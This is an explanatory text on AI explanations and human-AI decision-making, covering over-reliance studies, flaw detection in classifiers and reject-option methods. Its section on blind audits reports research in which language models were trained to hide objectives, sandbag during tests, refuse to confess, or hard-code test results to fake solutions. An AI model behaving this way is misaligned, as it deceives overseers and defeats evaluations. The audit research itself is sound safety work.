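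Two conditions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also included a warning when the AI was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions so that people think about them. Depending on the condition, participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group worked without AI.

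| Choice of the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who never saw its suggestion. Overall accuracy barely changed, presumably because participants made slightly more mistakes when the AI was right.

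Participants who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best prevented this. If a bank let employees choose their favourite interface, they might therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because every participant who could see a suggestion could also see its explanation.

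### When an explanation makes checking cheap

People may also over-rely on a model to save effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the task, they have little reason to use the explanation.

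In five studies, 731 online participants each had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and in some conditions it also highlighted a path to the exit it suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, over-reliance was higher on 25 × 25 mazes than on 10 × 10 ones. Showing the path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance on 50 × 50 mazes. The estimated reduction there was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), compared with 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) for the smallest mazes.

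Later studies changed the effort and the reward:

- When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, left, up"), people over-relied more than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version.
- When a right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, people over-relied less.

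These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable. But the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong suggestion contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. An explanation of a loan decision has no comparable sign that the decision is wrong. "Low income and no debts" accurately explains why the model refused Bob, whether or not he would have repaid the loan.

### The verifiability argument

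Fok and Weld, who also worked on Bansal's study, generalize from this difference. They argue that an explanation helps people decide on a single case only if it lets them verify whether the answer is correct. A highlighted path does this for a maze, because tracing a path takes much less effort than finding one. A passage from a trusted source does it for a factual question, such as where Einstein was born.

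Highlighting words in a film review does not show whether a model classified the review correctly. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model classifies a review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader has to read all of it to judge the model's answer.

Explanations that only describe how a model reached its answer are of limited help. When the model is wrong for a reason that sounds credible, the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. The model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the right answer. Even if they don't, they have to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation has saved them no work.

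Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. If a model draws a valid path to a maze's exit, the path is enough to confirm the exit, even if the model found the exit in an unrelated way. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking an answer. The argument applies only to single decisions, and a developer who wants to change the model still needs to know what it actually computes.

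Whether an explanation can verify a lending decision depends on what counts as a right answer. If the bank's policy is to lend to everyone with a low income and no debts, Alice can use the sufficient reason for refusing Bob a loan to verify that the refusal breaks the policy. If a right answer means correctly predicting whether Bob will repay, no explanation can verify it, because the outcome is not yet in his file.

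### How well the argument fits the experiments

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification.

| Explanation allows verification | Team beats both person and model | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, and borderline cases leave room for judgement. Only five results are in the last group, and one is the maze experiment, in which the benefit appeared only for large mazes. Experiments that classified explanations in advance would test the argument better.

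A later study of professional fraud analysts gives the argument some support. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with an online retailer whose model gives each purchase a risk score. Three of the retailer's analysts reviewed 500 real past transactions in each of seven conditions. They could approve a transaction, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

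The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase. Wrongly blocking a customer cost 0.8 times the value, because some customers would pay another way and most would come back.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
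| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree models) | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| With randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

Compared with the score alone, the real explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost or the accuracy, but they increased the share of decisions the analysts were sure of by more than ten percentage points. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per decision. Practice probably does not explain the slowdown, since the explanations came in the last stage and practice normally makes people faster. It could explain part of the speed gain from the risk score, which came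 after the stage with data only.

This matches what Fok and Weld would expect, since the features that raised a risk score do not prove that a purchase is fraudulent. Contacting the customer can settle the matter, and analysts could pass the case on to have this done. The study had only three analysts, so it cannot show how other experts would behave, but it does show how much the choice of measure matters. In an earlier study with the same analysts, explanations appeared to improve accuracy, but that study used an artificial mix of half fraudulent and half honest purchases and ignored their value. In the newer study, about 15% of purchases were fraudulent, as in practice. The risk score improved accuracy there too, but it hardly changed how many frauds the analysts caught, so the retailer lost about as much money as before.

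*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

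The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with its help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

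The meta-analysis does not settle the dispute about verifiability, because it did not separate explanations that allow verification from those that do not. If most explanations in these experiments did not allow verification, as in Fok and Weld's table, Fok and Weld's argument would also imply little effect on average. The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect combinations of factors.

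Two of the earlier experiments suggest that people need a reason to check a prediction, as well as an explanation that makes checking easier than doing the task unaided. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by changing when people saw an explanation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did so by paying more for right answers. Fok and Weld accept that motivation matters. The book-review result is harder to reconcile with their argument, though the improvement may have come more from how easy the reviews were than from the explanations.

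### Written explanations, sources and expressed doubt

A language model can explain its advice fluently, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their facts or logic. A model can also easily write a plausible explanation for either answer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. Because the prompt already gave the verdict, a convincing explanation was little evidence that the verdict was right.

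*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without plain-language explanations. Explanations increased the share of decisions in which participants relied appropriately on the advice by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, explanations that make people equally more likely to follow right and wrong advice will increase appropriate reliance overall without making people better at spotting mistakes.

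This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is right. But it is less clear that explanations made participants worse at refusing wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sources appear more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit the verifiability argument, because readers can check a source and can notice a contradiction.

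In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. Both associations were fairly small, and distrust may have led participants to check the evidence, rather than the reverse. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

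*Adjust for Trust* proposes adapting the advice to the user's trust. It hypothesizes that showing supporting explanations only when trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations are a reason for caution, because they changed how often people agreed with the model without making people significantly more accurate.

A model can also express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Less personal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

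Such phrases can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. The meta-analysis found no average benefit from showing confidence, but Steyvers and colleagues measured people's beliefs about the answers, not whether they acted on them.

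## Whether explanations reveal a flawed model

An explanation helps Alice with Bob's case only if she can use it to check the refusal. The bank, by contrast, uses explanations to decide whether to keep, withdraw or change the model. A bad reason can count against a model even when the prediction is right, but such reasons are hard to find among thousands of predictions.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

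In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

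Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project still did not use the networks for patient care. A system that learned readable rules had concluded that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. But a hospital that treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would withhold the care that had kept them alive.

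The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where anyone can find and change the weight for asthma.

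Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a score, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ depends on one feature and each fᵢⱼ on two, so a doctor can inspect every term as a graph or a heat map. On a dataset of 14,199 patients, the model's test AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

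The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the last two results have the same cause as the asthma result. Researchers on the earlier project had feared additional flaws of this kind. A doctor can repair the model by deleting a term or redrawing its graph.

Whether such a pattern is a flaw depends on how people use the model. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, but a doctor is deciding what that care should be.

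### Editing an additive model by hand

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making these edits. In the paper's example, doctors redraw the age graph so that the predicted risk of death rises gradually between 81 and 87. The tool shows how each edit changes the model's measured performance and describes the patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so doctors can record their reasons and undo a change.

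The loan classifier can take the same form. It gives one point for a high income with no repaid loan and one point for a low income with debts, and grants a loan to anyone with a point. Each term depends on two features, so the developer could show Alice two small grids. If she changed the entry for "low income, no debts" from 0 to 1, Bob would get his loan, but so would customer 100, who should be refused under her second rule.

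Removing the asthma term will probably make the model look less accurate, because the asthmatic patients in the test data did survive more often. A doctor who kept only the edits that improved measured accuracy would therefore leave in the asthma term, which is the model's most dangerous error.

### Snow behind the wolves

Few models are as readable as this one, so most searches for flaws rely on explanations of individual predictions. To test whether people could find a flaw this way, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

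Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same images with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

| Students' answers | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
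| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the images again without explanations. And because snow determined every prediction, the students could hardly miss it in the explanations.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two versions of their religion classifier. They trained the second version after removing many misleading words. The original was more accurate on test messages from the same archive (94% against 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on web pages about the same subjects (69.0% against 57.3%). The workers saw explanations from both versions side by side, and most chose the second, even though the original had higher test accuracy. A bank with only one model could not make this kind of comparison.

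### Copyright tags on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a flaw that nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The team examined two image classifiers that both recognized horses with high accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs.

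Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards from the output and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For horse pictures, one classifier's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while the other's were on a tag in the bottom left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers edited images to confirm that the second classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

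Reading heat maps one at a time takes a lot of work, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy to sort them:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same size.
3. Group similar heat maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use the algorithm's output to identify clearly separated groups, and have a person inspect those.

SpRAy found four groups among the flawed classifier's horse pictures. The highest scores were on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

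SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the classifier that had looked sound. The software padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the classifier had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Sorting helps because a small random sample of explanations can miss a flaw. If a tag appears in a fifth of the pictures, ten randomly chosen explanations have an 11% chance of including none with the tag. If a spurious feature appears in only 1% of cases, that chance is 90%, and a reader needs about 300 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A program can do this reading by clustering the explanations, but clustering finds patterns that recur often, so it can still miss a rare flaw.

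### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

Researchers can measure how often explanations miss a flaw by deliberately planting one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of flaw and checked whether feature attributions revealed them. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attributions, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating for each of three attribution methods, where the paper states it.

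| Flaw | What the attributions showed | Testers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4, 4, 3 |
| Each class has its own background | High scores for the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Some training labels are wrong | Almost the same maps as with correct labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Part of the network is reset to its untrained state | No visible change for several methods | Rejected |
| Inputs are of an unfamiliar kind | Sometimes similar maps to those of a suitable model | Rejected |

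The testers rejected the last three models mainly because they saw wrong predictions, so the attributions contributed little. The background was the only flaw for which attributions mattered much. Most testers noticed that the highlighted areas were not what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. An explanation can therefore reveal a flaw without leading people to reject the model.

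The reset networks also showed that some attribution methods are unfaithful. If a method produces nearly the same picture after a reset erases the upper layers' learned weights, the picture cannot describe how those layers contribute to a prediction.

### Flaws that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag, but she has no reason to suspect this. If she did, she could add the tag to an X-ray and see whether the attribution highlights it. Otherwise, she may look only at X-rays without the tag, where the attribution cannot highlight it.

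The researchers added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as flawed if adding this feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved in every such test. They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score near 0 and identical images score 1. The table shows the range of similarity scores across four attribution methods for hand X-rays with a tag.

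| Heat maps compared | Similarity | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | High, to confirm a suspicion |
| Flawed and sound models on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | Low, to give some warning |
| Sound model on tagged images, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | Low, to avoid a false alarm |

Attributions could confirm that a model used a suspected tag, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on a blurred background.

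Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that the methods would not alert an engineer to an unknown flaw. The figures are less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. These methods' heat maps did differ between the two models. But the engineer has no sound model for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged X-ray would not point her to the tag. The 2022 paper *Explainer Divergence Scores* disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious features.

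The second part of the study asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: an attribution from SmoothGrad, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on user-defined concepts.

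| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered the flawed model's median from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. A bank that became unsure about a model might investigate it further, but these ratings alone would not make the bank withdraw it.

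### Flaws in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Much of this training is unsupervised, meaning it uses unlabeled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses LRP-based explanation methods and reports that reliance on spurious features is widespread in models trained this way. A classifier built on a flawed foundation model may inherit the flaw, and its developer may never see the data that caused it.

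An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), studied models that learn what normal images look like and flag exceptions. It compared the pixels each model relied on with human annotations of the anomaly. Every model sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason, and these reasons varied between models. Combining several models reduced the problem.

### Blind audits of language models

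A language model may have a flaw that appears only in certain conversations. For example, it may favour one country when discussing policy. In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they are a form of behavioural testing. White-box tools, which inspect or alter the model's internal signals, are closer to explanation queries.

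In a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including sound models. Its auditors received five models, two that hid part of their ability during tests and three sound ones with odd but harmless habits.

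The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the models' internal signals. They missed one flawed model and flagged all three sound ones as flawed. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. The internal probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the models' odd habits also triggered the probes.

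Automated agents can run such audits more often than human teams. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

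| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

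The best tools were therefore better behavioural tests, which worked because a second model supplied many varied prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did about 3.5 points worse than ordinary chat on models trained more strongly not to confess.

White-box tools helped with some behaviours. Ordinary chat exposed one group's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into more readable features, the agent was pointed towards AI policy and exposed the scepticism in 8 of 16. But continuing an answer with prompts from a second model exposed it in 15 of 16.

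Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had useful evidence. One model faked solutions to programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Similarly, people in the 2020 study of image classifiers noticed a strange heat map and still recommended the model. A more capable agent might make better use of the evidence.

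AuditBench may make auditing look easier than it is, because narrow training of this kind can leave traces that a naturally occurring flaw would not. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model. Taylor and colleagues' result suggests such false alarms could be common.

### What an explanation adds to a held-out test set

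As the religion classifier showed, a model that relies on a spurious feature can score well on a held-out test set from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier labels an animal a wolf if the picture contains snow and a husky if it doesn't. If 95% of the test pictures show wolves with snow or huskies without it, the classifier's accuracy is 95%. On equal numbers of wolves and huskies photographed in summer, its accuracy would be 50%, because it would label every animal a husky.

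Test cases from a different source can reveal the flaw without any explanation, as the web pages about religion did. They also show how much the flaw reduces accuracy. But someone has to know which difference to test, and explanations are most useful for suggesting it. A heat map suggested that the horse classifier relied on the source tag, and the researchers then tested this by removing and adding tags. The test was needed because an attribution can highlight a feature that the model doesn't use.

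Explanations that look sensible are much weaker evidence than explanations that reveal a problem. The sensible ones may come from cases where the spurious feature is absent, or the method may be unable to show the flaw. A bank should not keep a model just because a sample of its explanations looks reasonable.

Researchers could hardly have collected a better test set for the pneumonia model. The hospitals had given most of the asthmatic patients intensive care, and withholding that care to learn what happened without it would have been unethical. To find the flaw, someone with enough medical knowledge to recognize it had to inspect what the model had learned.

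## Rejecting a prediction

A bank may want to keep using a model it knows is flawed while the developer repairs it, and even a sound model makes wrong predictions for some customers. In both situations, the bank can use the model to decide most applications and pass the rest to Alice. Researchers call this a reject option, selective prediction or abstention. Since each rejected case takes Alice time, the bank needs a rule for deciding which cases to reject.

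### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let e be the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of rejecting a prediction, and p the probability that the model's top class is right. Acting on the prediction costs e(1 − p) on average, and rejecting it costs r. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when e(1 − p) > r, which is the same as

p < 1 − r/e.

With e = 1 and r = 0.2, the bank should reject predictions whose top class has a probability below 0.8.

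| Probability of the top class | Expected cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | reject |

Answering all three costs 0.60 in expectation. Rejecting only the last costs 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40.

Lending to someone who defaults rarely costs the same as refusing someone who would have repaid. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to pick the class with the lowest expected cost and reject if even that cost exceeds r. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs 1, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 0.2, and a review by Alice costs r = 0.1. If a customer repays with probability q, the expected cost is 1 − q for lending and 0.2q for refusing. Both exceed 0.1 when q is between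 0.5 and 0.9, so Alice should review those customers.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 85% of the time when it gives its top class a probability of 0.85. If it is right only 70% of the time, answering for the middle customer in the table has an expected cost of 0.30. The bank would still answer, for a total expected cost of 0.55, although rejecting two customers would reduce the total to 0.45.

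A developer can recalibrate the model on held-out cases, so that 0.85 becomes 0.70 and the customer falls below the threshold. But recalibration usually raises or lowers the probabilities without changing the order of the cases. If the model gives a wrong prediction a higher probability than a right one, it will still do so afterwards. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) finds that such calibration therefore does little to bring a model closer to an ideal ranking of its predictions. Calibration is still worth doing when the bank derives its threshold from costs, but it makes almost no difference if the bank rejects the 5% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

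### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a prediction. A case is ambiguous if similar customers have had different outcomes, for instance if half of them repaid. It is novel if the training data contain few or no similar customers, as with the first applicant who earns a living from online videos. More training examples help with novel cases. For ambiguous cases, the bank needs more information about the customer, such as bank statements, and some of these cases can't be resolved at all.

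A single probability can hide whether a prediction is uncertain because the outcome itself is uncertain or because the training data did not settle the answer. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) includes a standard way to separate the two, which trains ten models on random resamples of the training data. Suppose all ten give one applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying, while for another applicant five give 0.99 and five give 0.01. The average probability is 0.5 for both, so its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for both. The entropy of the individual models' predictions averages 1 bit for the first applicant but only 0.08 for the second. Subtracting this average from the 1 bit gives 0 bits for the first applicant and 0.92 for the second, which measures how far the models disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the training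 data did not settle the answer.

### Softmax confidence and the Trust Score

Neural networks usually produce a raw score z for each class, which the softmax function converts to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

Softmax converts raw scores of 2 for "refuse" and 0 for "grant" into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The largest probability, called the softmax confidence, is a common score for deciding what to reject because it requires no extra computation. But the formula doesn't account for whether the applicant resembles the training data, so a novel case can get a confidence close to 1.

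Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the prediction with the training examples instead. Their Trust Score is

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

Before measuring, they can remove the most isolated training examples of each class, which may be outliers. Suppose a new applicant is at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest past customer in the "grant" class and 0.3 from the nearest in the "refuse" class. An approval would score 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a refusal would score 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, a warning that the model may be wrong.

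Under certain assumptions about the data, a high Trust Score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those features. The prediction can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous cases. The score also doesn't distinguish between the two grounds for rejection, since it is close to 1 both for an applicant midway between the classes and for one far from everybody.

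On five standard datasets and with three kinds of classifier, the Trust Score consistently identified right and wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did. On images it did little or no better, and Jiang and colleagues call their result on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, essentially negative. A loan file with twenty features is more like the data on which the score worked.

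### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on. For each, record how badly the right answer fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. For a new applicant, compute the same number for "grant" and for "refuse".
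3. For each class, count the past cases whose number is at least as high, add 1 and divide by 100. The result is the p-value of that class.
4. Keep every class whose p-value is above a chosen limit ε.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and Bob's p-values are 0.40 for "refuse" and 0.12 for "grant". The set contains both classes, so it does not decide his case. An applicant unlike anyone in the data might have p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 and get an empty set. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) accepts only sets with one class. It rejects a set of both classes for ambiguity and an empty set for novelty.

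The prediction set contains the right class with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model is. This guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. It could therefore fail in a recession, when new cases may differ from past ones.

It is tempting to conclude that at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. But the 5% applies to all the sets, including those with both classes, which can never be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among accepted predictions is

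σ = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single),

where P(empty) and P(single) are the shares of empty and one-class sets. Suppose that 1,000 applicants produce 600 one-class sets, 390 sets with both classes and 10 empty ones. The method allows about 50 errors. The empty sets account for 10, which leaves 40 among the 600 accepted predictions, or 6.7%.

The formula is exact only if the system learns the right answer after every case. With a fixed set of past cases, as in the steps above, the bank also has to allow for that set's limited size. If the model is weak, meeting the guarantee can mean rejecting many cases. In one of the paper's examples, a simple classifier of chemicals could not accept more than about 40% of cases at any value of ε.

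### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same r for every rejection, but Alice also makes mistakes, and more on some cases than on others. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes her error rate into account. If she is wrong with probability q on a given kind of case and her time costs c, the cost of rejection becomes r = e·q + c. The bank should then pass the case to her when

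e(1 − p) > e·q + c.

Suppose a salaried applicant and a self-employed applicant both have a top-class probability of 0.75 under the model, with e = 1 and c = 0.1. Alice is wrong about 10% of salaried applicants and 35% of self-employed ones. Passing the salaried applicant to Alice has an expected loss of 0.20, less than the 0.25 for acting on the prediction. Passing the self-employed applicant to her has an expected loss of 0.45, so the bank should act on the prediction for that applicant, even though the model's probability is the same for both.

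To train such a system, the developer needs records of Alice's decisions on cases with known outcomes, including cases that the model would normally handle. The estimate of q can also go out of date. If the system sends her only hard cases, or far more of them than before, she may make more mistakes than she did in the recorded cases.

### Risk, coverage and the area under the curve

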